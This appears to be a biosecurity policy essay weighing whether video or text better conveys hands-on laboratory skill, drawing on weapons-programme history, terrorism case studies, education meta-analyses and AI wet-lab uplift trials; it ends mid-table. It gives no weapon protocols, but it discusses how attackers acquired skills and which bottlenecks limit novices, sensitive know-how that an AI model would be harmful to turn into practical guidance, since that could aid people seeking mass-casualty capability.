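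The learning times are also estimates, based on roughly sixty years of collective laboratory experience. Experience can mislead, though. The former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed were also experienced, and at first they called the work easy. The estimate in the table is compatible with Olvera's report that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before they can move liquid properly with a laboratory pipette, because fifty attempts at a short task might take only a few days.

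If the spectrum is roughly right, it limits how much time a demonstration could save. Manual skills are the easiest to show, but a novice can learn them in weeks without a supervisor, so even an excellent video could save only part of that time. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and a film of a procedure going well contains little about them. Saving a few weeks might still matter if novices often lose patience early, but the effect would be smaller than people may have in mind when they describe hands-on skill as the main obstacle.

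### When is a laboratory result a weapon?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The "de-skilling" narrative is the claim that a new technology removes the need for expertise. She traces it to the 1980s and notes that people have made the same claim about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, CRISPR gene editing and now AI.

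Her main objection is that most assessments cover only whether a lone actor or small group could design or make a biological agent, and leave out the later stages of turning it into a weapon. Each later stage needs different skills and can fail in new ways. Somebody also has to make the stages fit together and keep the project running when supplies fall short or people leave. American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed partway through this process.

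The most direct evidence about instructions comes from the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even with that help, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to their site, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

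Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which she finds in individuals, teams and an organisation's working habits. She argues that anyone repeating past work, or adapting it for a new purpose, needs all of this knowledge.

She also doubts that AI advice can fill the gap, because a novice can't tell whether the advice is right, and even perfect advice doesn't provide the skill to carry it out or adjust it to local conditions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, support her concern about errors. They found that models had often given novices incorrect advice in a laboratory trial, though better models can reduce such errors.

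Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents can be insufficient even for professional staff, but weaker evidence about the minimum a person would need to cause harm, because someone with cruder aims wouldn't have to reproduce another programme's work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that every kind of tacit knowledge is necessary holds, at most, for people trying to repeat what an earlier team did.

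Breivik's case also fits poorly with her emphasis on organisation, since he put a whole project together by himself. It doesn't refute her, because explosives differ from biology, but it does show that one person can sometimes do without the teams and management that a state programme needs. A lone actor has to do all the work himself, though he doesn't have to keep secrets from colleagues.

Her historical point about de-skilling can support either side. Decades of warnings have not been followed by a wave of biological attacks, but that may be because the work is hard or because very few people have wanted to attempt it. Some techniques have also become easier, as Dennis's example of machines for copying DNA shows.

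Jia and colleagues have to defend the claim that the simplest path needs only basic skills. Their evidence about degrees and student competitions can't support it, because it concerns how people learn laboratory work, not how much laboratory work an attack would take. The claim might be true, but a detailed public argument for or against it would be dangerous, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust each side.

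Much of the disagreement comes from each side having a different outcome in mind. Basic skills might be enough for a laboratory task but far from enough to make a military weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI tools in real experiments, and what difficulties they meet. That would be better than guessing, but observing scientists won't show what a novice could do.

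### Extremists and online training

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguishes techne, which is abstract technical knowledge, from mētis, which is practical knowledge that people gain from experience. He argues that the internet lets militants share a great deal of techne, such as the instructions in a bomb-making manual, but isn't much use for spreading the experience they need to carry out an attack. He therefore rejects the common view that online material can replace training camps and practice.

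On Kenney's account, a recording could have much the same weakness as a manual, because a video can show a technique and still leave the viewer without any experience of doing it. He offers the limited value of online training as one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had not made more use of it. But organisers may also have feared surveillance or preferred to meet recruits before trusting them, so low use of online training is only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

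Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined who produced the training material on jihadist websites and why. She found a vast amount of it but few organised attempts by al-Qaeda to train anyone online. She concluded that the internet was a "resource bank", maintained and used largely by self-radicalised sympathisers, rather than a "virtual training camp" run from above. People using a resource bank have to teach themselves, without a camp's instructors to set exercises and correct their mistakes.

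Some sympathisers later tried to provide the missing instruction. Stenersen (2013), in *'Bomb-making for beginners'*, studied online courses in which jihadists tried to help others learn. Few people took part actively, but the courses attracted wide interest, which she took as a sign of demand for more. People who already had access to plenty of instructions may still have wanted a teacher, but they may also have wanted company or been curious. The number of people who look at a course is a poor guide to how many learn from it.

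Both writers wrote about an internet without capable AI models. A chatbot can answer a sympathiser's questions at any hour, which a resource bank cannot, so Stenersen's contrast is less sharp than it was. Kenney's argument is less affected, because a chatbot's answer may be more relevant than a page in a manual but still doesn't give the reader experience.

### The Manchester Arena inquiry

The most careful public examination of what an attacker may have learned from a video is *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023). It considers how the bomber and his brother learned to build the device used in the May 2017 attack on Manchester Arena, which killed twenty-two people. Neither brother had qualifications in chemistry or any other relevant subject.

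Saunders, a former High Court judge who chaired the inquiry, found it likely that the brothers had watched a particular instructional video, or one very like it. The video had been online at a suitable time, and the police thought the brothers' device closely resembled the one it showed. There was no direct evidence that either brother had watched it, but the police had recovered only two of the fourteen electronic devices the brothers used, so the lack of a viewing record is weak evidence that they didn't.

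He did not think the video could be "a complete explanation" of what they knew. He thought the bomber could not have completed the work from memory of a video, or even by following one as it played. He also considered whether the bomber might have had detailed instructions that were never found, but thought it unlikely that the man could have followed them without practising first.

Saunders concluded that the bomber had probably received instruction in Libya, where he spent the summer of 2016 and about a month shortly before the attack. Investigators knew more about his life in Britain and found no sign of a teacher there. His preparations also changed after the second visit in a way that suggested someone had advised him. The video did not cover how to avoid detection, and Saunders thought other people had probably helped him with that too.

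He took much the same view of written instructions and video, and thought neither would have been enough for this man without practice. Practice also mattered in the account of Breivik's case, although Breivik apparently practised alone, while the Manchester bomber probably got some of his practice from an instructor.

However, the inquiry doesn't prove that video fails. Nobody established who trained the bomber, when, or in what circumstances. Saunders inferred the training partly from his belief that a man with so little education could not have learned the work from instructions, so treating the training as independent evidence for that belief would be circular. His findings also concern what was more likely than not, which is the right standard for an inquiry but means he could still be wrong. Even on his account, the video probably helped, since he named it alongside the training in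 Libya as a likely source of the brothers' ability.

### What never becomes a case

Researchers usually hear about novices who succeeded, were caught or did something spectacular, and rarely about those who read the same instructions, failed and gave up. A single success therefore shows that something is possible but not how likely it is, because ten people or ten thousand may have tried for each one who succeeded.

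The missing cases could mislead in either direction. Unreported failures would make instructions look more effective than they are. But police may stop a plot before anyone knows whether it would have worked, and investigators may never recover the material an attacker learned from. People also download material they never open, so even a complete list of someone's files wouldn't show what they had studied.

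Research on terrorism has done little to fill these gaps. VOX-Pol's *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?* (2015) reports a review of 200 abstracts on online radicalisation. Only 13 of the studies used any data, and only four used primary data. Those four dealt mostly with extremist forums and social media, where researchers find people with radical views who may never be prepared to act on them. The review is more than a decade old and concerned radicalisation more than technical learning, but it is a reason not to treat confident claims in this field as measurements.

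Even full records of successful attackers would not show whether video helped them more than text. People who watch a video have usually read about the subject too, and the video normally includes spoken explanation. People also choose their own sources. Those who look for video may be weaker readers, or they may be more determined and have already tried everything else, so any difference in their success rate might have nothing to do with what they watched. To measure the effect of video, researchers would have to assign people to video or text, and they would have to use harmless skills.

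## When does video teach a practical skill better than text, and what does watching fail to teach?

Education researchers have run many experiments on harmless skills, such as bandaging a hand. On average, people who learn from video do slightly better than those taught in other ways, and the advantage may be larger for physical skills than for facts. But most experiments compared video with still pictures or a live teacher, and few compared it with written instructions. Most learners were students, often in medicine or nursing, who usually knew more about the task than a novice would.

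### What motion adds and what it costs

The instruction "Fold the dough over and press it down" leaves out how quickly to fold and where to put the other hand. A video shows both, and it gives some clues about how hard to press, such as how far the dough sinks under the baker's thumb.

A photograph can also show posture and a good result, so film differs from an illustrated page in showing movement. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, explain that a moving picture can show learners what they would otherwise have to imagine. Someone with two photographs of a half-tied knot has to work out how the rope got from one position to the other. They might get it wrong, or the effort might leave them too little attention for the rest of the task.

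A film keeps moving, which is a drawback because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A viewer still thinking about one step may miss the next. A reader can stop at a difficult sentence, reread an earlier one or search the page for a number. Berney and Betrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, add that a row of still pictures lets learners compare the stages of a process, whereas an animation shows only one stage at a time. They also describe an "illusion of understanding", in which people find an animation so easy to follow that they don't think hard about how one stage leads to the next.

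Berney and Betrancourt pooled many experiments and found that learners learned more from animation than from still pictures when they had no control over the pace, but found no clear advantage when learners had some control. This is puzzling because pausing and rewinding should help, and if speed were the main problem with animation, the opposite result would be more likely. More than two-thirds of the comparisons gave learners no control, so there was less evidence about the rest, and Berney and Betrancourt knew of no good evidence for any of the proposed explanations.

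The words that come with the pictures matter too. In the same review, animation had a clear advantage over still pictures when the lesson included spoken commentary or no words at all, but not when it included written text. The usual explanation is that people can listen while they watch, but they have to look away from the movement to read. (A still picture is unchanged when they look back.)

### Moving pictures against still ones

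Höffler and Leutner carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and so did Berney and Betrancourt. Both pairs measured the advantage of animation over still pictures in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much learners' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means the average learner with animation did better than about 64% of the learners with still pictures.

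Höffler and Leutner drew 76 comparisons between animation and still pictures from 26 studies published between 1973 and 2003. Animation did significantly better in 21 comparisons and still pictures in 2, while the other 53 showed no significant difference. An earlier review had argued that animations beat pictures only when they contained more information, so Höffler and Leutner included only studies in which the two versions had roughly the same content.

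The effect was much larger for physical skills, at 1.06, than for facts (0.44) or solving problems (0.24). An effect of 1.06 would put the average learner with animation ahead of about 86% of the learners with pictures. If that figure is right, seeing the motion helps a great deal when people learn a movement.

However, the average comes from only five comparisons in two papers. In one, undergraduates were taught to bandage a hand, and two comparisons of 30 people each gave effects of about 0.5 and 0.6. In the other, from 1973, military recruits were taught to take apart a piece of equipment, and the effects were between 1.1 and 1.4. The average therefore depends heavily on the 1973 paper.

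Some of the gap between physical skills and facts may also reflect what the animations showed. All five comparisons on physical skills used films of the movement that people had to learn, whereas more than a quarter of the comparisons on facts used animation merely as decoration. Decorative animation had no overall benefit for any kind of learning.

Berney and Betrancourt had more data, with 140 comparisons from 61 experiments and just over 7,000 participants, and found a smaller overall effect of 0.23. For procedural knowledge the effect was 0.39, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.92, so the true effect could be large or zero. This doesn't refute the earlier result for physical skills, because they included only computer animations that explained how something works and excluded video, which removed both papers on physical skills.

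None of these figures compares video with text. Several of the studies that Höffler and Leutner used also had a text-only group, but their analysis left those groups out. Narrated film plausibly beats plain text by more than it beats still pictures, because other research has found that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. But the two findings come from different experiments on different tasks, so researchers can't safely add their effects together.

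### Video in place of ordinary teaching

*Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) combined 105 randomised trials with 7,776 students. The effect size was 0.28 when video replaced another form of teaching and 0.80 when students got it on top of their usual teaching. The larger figure is less useful for comparing media because the students who got extra videos also got extra instruction.

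According to the publisher's press release, AERA's *Study* (2021), video raised scores by about 5 points out of 100 on tests of skill and about 2 points on tests of knowledge, compared with other teaching that included lectures, tutorials and assigned reading. The reviewers suggest that videos can show a skill in a real setting, whereas a class might see only an artificial demonstration. Video even did slightly better than face-to-face classes, which surprised Noetel. That doesn't necessarily mean video is better than a personal tutor, since a teacher with a full classroom may have little time to correct each student.

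Trenholm and Marmolejo-Ramos (2024), in *When Video Improves Learning in Higher Education*, reanalysed the same data and reached a less favourable conclusion. More than 80% of the studies came from health subjects such as medicine, nursing and dentistry. When video replaced other teaching, they found no significant difference between its effects on skills (0.27) and on knowledge (0.16). When it supplemented other teaching, the effect on skills was larger, but the difference was only just significant.

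They also object more broadly that most of the studies tested whether students could remember facts or follow procedures, so the results don't support using video for every university subject. This is a good objection to a general claim about higher education, but it matters less for practical skills, where following a procedure is a large part of what the learner has to do.

*Video-based approaches in health education* (Morgado, Botelho and colleagues, 2024) combined 40 studies and found effects on skills of 0.76 in medicine and 0.59 in nursing. The comparison groups received anything from a live demonstration to a written handout, and many of the studies had a high risk of bias. The effect on medical students' knowledge was 0.67, close to the effect on their skills. The effect on dental students' knowledge was 2.18, so large that it probably reflects problems in the studies more than the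 effect of video.

| Review | What video or animation competed with | Overall effect | Skills or procedures | Facts or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höffler and Leutner | Still pictures | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Berney and Betrancourt | Still pictures | 0.23 | 0.39, possibly zero | 0.34 |
| Noetel and colleagues | Lectures, tutorials, reading and other teaching | 0.28 as a replacement | About 5 points in 100 | About 2 points in 100 |
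| Morgado and colleagues | Mixed teaching without video | Not combined | 0.76 in medicine, 0.59 in nursing | 0.67 in medicine, 2.18 in dentistry |

The reviews consistently show that video usually helps a little. The evidence that it is especially good for physical skills is much weaker, because only Höffler and Leutner found a much larger benefit for those skills than for other kinds of learning.

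### Video against written instructions

A few trials have compared video with text more directly. *Effectiveness of an educational video as an instrument to refresh and reinforce the learning of a nursing technique* reports a randomised trial with 223 nursing students. Those who watched a video averaged 43.0 when they performed the technique, and those who read written information averaged 36.8, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The video seems to have helped the weakest students in particular, since the lowest score was 22 in the video group and 9 in the reading group.

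This is good evidence that video can beat text for a practical skill, but the students had already studied the technique in class and in a teaching laboratory about a month earlier. A video might work unusually well as a reminder, because viewers can connect what they see with a movement they have already made. The trial doesn't show whether someone who had never tried the technique would gain less from the video, or more because the text would make so little sense to them.

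Another trial found no advantage for video over an approach that began with a written case. *A randomized controlled pilot trial comparing the impact of access to clinical endocrinology video demonstrations* (Hibbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2013) describes how Maloney and colleagues randomly divided physiotherapy students into three groups. One group had a live demonstration and half an hour of supervised practice. Another watched a video and practised with a fellow student for ten minutes. The third read about an imaginary patient, worked out for themselves how to carry out the skill, filmed themselves doing it and received brief written comments from a tutor. All three groups performed equally well when tested by assessors who didn't know how they had learned.

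The result shows that people who start from text needn't be at a disadvantage if they also have to do the task and somebody corrects them, but not that text alone is as good as video alone. The students who started from the written case had to find out how to perform the skill, and may have watched videos to do so. The skills also included assessing and advising patients, which depend on judgement and conversation as well as movement.

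Researchers have also compared recorded and live demonstrations. In *Live demonstration versus procedural video*, 49 dental students learned a laboratory procedure by one method or the other. The average score was 6.7 after the live demonstration and 6.8 after the video. With so few students, the result is compatible with a true difference of about a point in either direction, but there was no sign that students lost much by watching a recording instead of a teacher. The result doesn't show how well they would have learned from written instructions.

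Video can also teach facts better than text. *Improved Learning Gain in Medical Students by Using Animated Whiteboard-Videos in Comparison to Textbooks in Surgery* compared two groups of students who began with similar knowledge. The video group later answered 80% of the questions correctly, and the textbook group 73%. The groups took the course in different semesters and weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have differed between them. But if the result is right, video's advantage can't come entirely from showing a movement. Good narration, careful selection of material or greater enjoyment could also help.

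The results vary even within a single trial. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training in the academic training of health professions* (2026) surveys a range of digital methods without combining their effects. It includes a trial by Hibbert and colleagues in which students given extra demonstration videos did better on two diabetes care tasks but not on examining the thyroid. Students have to find the thyroid partly by touch, which video might not be able to convey, but chance explains a single null result on one task just as well.

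### Confidence from watching

People tend to trust demonstrations as a way to learn. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked 500 people what kind of help they looked for when learning a new skill. About 63% said they would first watch somebody else do it, and 72% thought watching was the most effective help, ahead of written or spoken instructions.

Kardas and O'Brien then ran three experiments in which some participants watched a short clip once and others watched it 20 times in a row. Participants predicted how well they would do at the task. In the dart experiment, a separate group threw the darts, while in the other two, participants tried the task once themselves after making their predictions.

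| Task | Predicted score after 1 viewing | Predicted score after 20 | Actual score after 1 viewing | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Dancing the moonwalk (rating from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (% correct) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Seeing the clip more often raised people's expectations every time. It didn't significantly change how well anybody did.

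The overconfidence seems to come specifically from watching. In another experiment, people rated their confidence that they could pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who watched the trick 20 times averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for those who watched it once. The same extra time with written instructions barely raised confidence. The effect also mostly disappeared when Kardas and O'Brien cropped the film to hide the performer and show only the table. Viewers apparently needed to see the actions to feel that they were learning them.

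Briefly holding the juggling pins corrected some of the overconfidence. After watching a juggler 20 times, some participants held the pins for a minute without throwing them, and then decided that they had learned less than they had thought. Others wrote an explanation of the technique or read the pins' weight and dimensions, but neither made much difference. This suggests that people know what the movement looks like but underestimate how different it will feel to do.

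These experiments don't show that watching teaches nothing. Everyone who attempted a task had seen the clip at least once, so we can't tell how people would have done without it. The clips lasted only a few seconds, and nobody got to practise. Rewatching a longer lesson that explained different mistakes might help more than rewatching the same dart throw. Kardas and O'Brien also leave open the possibility that repeated watching helps people learn faster once they begin to practise.

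Overconfidence could raise or lower what people eventually achieve. Some may take on a task they would otherwise have avoided, persist and learn it, while others may practise too little because they think they already know how. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a video helped them.

### Practice and correction

Practice gives people information that film can't, such as how heavy a tool is or how much a material resists, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what they should be doing. *Does an instructional video as a stand-alone tool promote the acquisition...* (Ott, Demare and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 78 final-year medical students learning an emergency procedure. One group watched a ten-minute video, and the other spent ten minutes practising on a training model without instructions. The students who watched the video scored an average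 of 14.8 out of 20, against 7.7 for those who practised.

A week later, the groups switched. The students who had started with practice watched the video, and their average rose to 15.9. Those who had started with the video practised without it, and their average fell to 12.5. They had probably forgotten some of the steps, and practising without instructions didn't help them remember. In a second trial, 60 other students watched the video and practised in the same session. They averaged 16.5 whichever they did first.

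In these trials, students seem to have learned most of what they needed from the video and a little more from practice. How much more is uncertain, because the students who watched and practiced in one session were a different group from those who only watched. All the students had tried a similar procedure with the same device a year earlier, so many of them already knew roughly how it felt.

Most importantly, the students who practised had no instructions. Ott and colleagues scored them with a checklist, which rewards remembering the right steps. A written list of those steps might have raised their scores nearly as much as the video did. The trials are therefore strong evidence that instructions help, but they give little reason to prefer video over text.

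*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) compares watching with being taught. In the experiment, 184 adults learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone. Some saw only finished flakes, while others watched a tutor at work but couldn't interact. In other groups, the tutor could adjust the learner's grip, gesture or talk. Learners did better with teaching, and best when the tutor could talk. Watching alone gave no clear advantage over seeing the finished flakes.

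This result is surprising for such a manual skill. One likely reason is that a viewer sees everything the tutor does but may not know which part matters, and a few words can point it out. The result isn't evidence for written instructions, because a tutor who talks, unlike a text, can respond to the learner's mistakes. The experiment may also understate how well a good demonstration teaches, because each learner went on to teach the next, so most of the tutors were beginners.

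Some evidence suggests that correction helps even when it comes later and in writing. In another trial covered by the 2026 survey, students filmed themselves performing clinical skills and sent the films to tutors for comments. They did better in a practical exam at the end of the semester than students who had only the regular classes. However, making the films also gave them more practice, so the comments may not explain all of the difference.

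How much a learner needs a tutor depends partly on whether they can see their own mistakes. Somebody throwing darts can see where each dart lands and adjust the next throw, but somebody learning to swim may not know that their head is in the wrong position, and could practise the same mistake for months. Comparing a video of good swimming with a film of themselves might help, but they would still have to notice the difference and know how to correct it. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study had the same problem until a Moscow physicist watched them work.

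### Which tasks favour video?

Video has the clearest advantage over text when people have to learn a movement and can see the important parts of it. Tying a knot is a good example, because the path of the rope is hard to describe but easy to show. It also helps if people can see whether the result is right, because they can then compare their own attempt with the one on the screen. The advantage should be smaller when the text comes with good pictures.

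Text is better than video for exact amounts, long lists and instructions that depend on circumstances. A baker checking how much flour to use would rather glance at a recipe than search through a video. Text also makes it easier to explain what to do if the dough is too wet. A video's narration can include all of this, but the viewer has to remember it or find the right moment again.

Switching from text to video may make little difference when success depends mainly on touch or on catching mistakes that learners tend not to notice, even if the task looks very physical.

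*A comparative study of the effectiveness of virtual reality-based and text-based training in sterile preparation* compares results on separate steps within one task, which is rare. In this 2026 pilot, some people learned to prepare sterile medicines in virtual reality and others learned from text without pictures. The virtual reality group did better on steps that required coordination and fluid movement, while the text group did better on measuring and on checking their work. Virtual reality lets people take part as well as watch, so the result may not carry over to ordinary video, and a pilot can't establish how large the differences are. Still, the pattern suggests that a trial with only one score for a whole task could find no difference between video and text even if each was much better for half of the steps.

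## What have laboratory trials of AI help found about video and text?

Laboratory trials of AI help have not compared one medium with another. They have compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, and the AI groups have done about as well or slightly better. In the largest trial, everyone could watch videos and the researchers varied only who had AI, so the trial can't show whether AI would help more if it could demonstrate techniques. Participants did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is a reason to suspect that it would. The trials are still closer to the question than most education experiments, because beginners were doing real biology.

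### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, about half studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

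Over eight weeks, each participant could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but no techniques. For each task, participants got a goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to find their own method. They worked alone, could try as often as they liked, and couldn't email or message anyone for help. Scientists judged whether each sample was good enough without knowing which group it came from.

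Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers kept them separate and used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a virus that cannot spread by itself. Participants also had a warm-up task, handling tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette, and a final task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

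| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

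The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, since somebody making a virus from scratch would need them all. Five people completed all three without AI and four with it. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could have changed that result. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting success by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Almost everyone had expected more successes. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

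The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner than those without it, and typically needed three attempts rather than four. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the groups may be less well matched than they were at the start. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one significant result is due to chance.

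In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or lowered the chance of success, and it is unlikely to have tripled that chance on the average task. The model also gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, even though fewer people with AI completed them, because it uses the results of each task to inform its estimates for the others.

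People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so a small early lead could produce much of the pattern.

### Why did participants prefer YouTube?

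At the end of the trial, participants in both groups cited YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource, including any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from demonstration than from text. This is reasonable, but the trial gives it little support.

The survey answers are hard to interpret partly because the AI group had models from three companies. If some people credited ChatGPT and others Claude or Gemini, YouTube could come first even if more people valued AI than valued video. The AI group also used AI models more than any single website. They may have used AI for most things and YouTube for the few that mattered most, but the survey can't show that.

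People can be wrong about what helped them. Kardas and O'Brien's volunteers grew more confident each time they rewatched a clip without getting any better, so learners may overestimate how much a video taught them. Opinions about AI were also unreliable in the Active Site trial. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it was helping.

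Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their study of computer-based biology problems. Participants most often chose explanations of concepts as AI's most useful help, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But in the participants' answers, AI use was associated with far more correction of major errors and no clear increase in independent explanation. The researchers concluded that error correction may account for more of the improvement than the help participants said they valued.

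Participants' behaviour is slightly better evidence than their self-reports. Hong and colleagues checked whether people who searched YouTube more were more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.45 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.96 to 2.18, so this could easily be chance.

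The link looked stronger among people without AI (1.62) than among those with it (1.08), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and searching for videos didn't detectably change how much AI helped. If the difference were real, it might mean that AI can partly replace video.

Even a strong link wouldn't show that the videos caused the success. Diligent people may both search more and practise more. People who are stuck may also search more, which would hide a real benefit. Searches are also a poor measure of viewing, since someone may rewatch one video many times or search repeatedly without finishing any.

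Photographs provided even less evidence. Participants could upload pictures of their work and ask the models what had gone wrong, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). About 40% apparently never uploaded an image, but the researchers couldn't recover uploads to Claude, so the true share may be lower. This comparison also tests the images people give to models, whereas YouTube's popularity concerns the form in which people receive instructions.

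The pattern across tasks also fits poorly with the suggestion. The gap between the groups was largest in cell culture, at almost 14 percentage points, yet a mostly textual aid should have made little difference there if text can't convey sterile technique or what healthy cells look like. The models may have helped with the parts that text conveys well, such as the order of the steps, while videos showed both groups the technique. Text and video would then complement each other. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what a step is called and then search for a video of it.

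More than half of the people without AI also succeeded at cell culture, even though they had no teacher. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that people need a mentor to learn such work. They call the success rate much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. Existing videos may have helped, but so may written protocols and weeks of practice.

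All participants could use YouTube, yet about 94% failed to complete the core tasks, so access to video wasn't enough to get most of them through the whole sequence. A model that only reproduced what is already on YouTube would have offered them little new. A model that generated video of the right step on the right equipment might do better, but no participant had one.

### Wrong advice before the work began

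Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, investigated what had happened when novices attempted the trial's cloning task. They compared the AI group's conversations with the models to the participants' laboratory notebooks.

Before doing any cloning, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. People do this at a computer, and it needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so the bench work seemed to be the main obstacle.

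According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%.

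Weaknesses in the models were partly responsible. Hong and colleagues observed that the models often recommended the wrong materials, and that people with AI made their first request sooner but were no quicker to make a correct one. Rodriguez and colleagues add that mid-2025 models responded badly to the poorly written questions that beginners tend to ask.

A demonstration of good technique wouldn't have helped anyone who was using the wrong DNA. They needed accurate advice on which DNA to use, and text can supply that. A video could also have explained how to choose, but only if the person or model that made it could give the right answer.

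The 41% figure probably overestimates how well the whole group would have done at the bench, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more careful and so might have done better than the rest at everything. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. The figure also isn't a pure measure of manual skill, since some of the 17 who failed with a workable plan may have run out of time or received more bad advice later.

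Still, the trial's numbers allow a rough comparison between better advice and better technique. In the AI group, 12 of the 77 people succeeded at cloning. If all 60 who asked for materials had ended up with a workable plan, and had then succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded. If the plans had stayed the same but a demonstration had halved the failures among those 29, about 20 would have succeeded. Both obstacles were large, so removing only one would have left many people failing.

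A demonstration would also help more if the written advice were better. Halving the failures at the bench adds eight or nine successes if 29 people arrive with a workable plan, but about 18 if 60 do. Written advice has improved since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If novices now start with better plans, poor physical skill may cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and a demonstration could help more than it would have in 2025.

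But the reanalysis covers only the group with AI. The people without AI succeeded at cloning about as often, and they may have chosen the wrong DNA just as often. So the reanalysis shows that wrong advice was part of what held the AI group back, but not how much uplift correct advice would have given.

### A talking assistant at Los Alamos

Before Active Site published its results, other researchers had released only a few small or short studies of novices doing hands-on biology with AI. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues saw early volunteers stop using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice and go back to text. Of these studies, the pilot came closest to testing live AI guidance at a bench.

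Some volunteers said the assistant interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble placing the camera so that the assistant could see their work. These complaints are about an assistant that watches and talks, not about a film or picture of someone carrying out the technique. The researchers also gave the volunteers little guidance on using the system, and didn't count how many people preferred text or compare how well they did.

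The invented red button, which volunteers looked for on equipment that had none, is also weak evidence against video. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to a text version using ChatGPT o1, a model designed to reason before it answers. But this changed both the model and the medium, so either change could explain the improvement. The researchers also mention that people in the AI group encountered false details about the equipment, so text may not have solved the problem completely.

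Participants said that o1's text answers were often far too detailed, and that reading them slowed the work down. A short, accurate clip might have been quicker to use. Despite their experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues expect vision, video and voice to be essential to any AI assistant that would be really useful to someone with little skill.

In the pilot, ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had o1, which they questioned by typing. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

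| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
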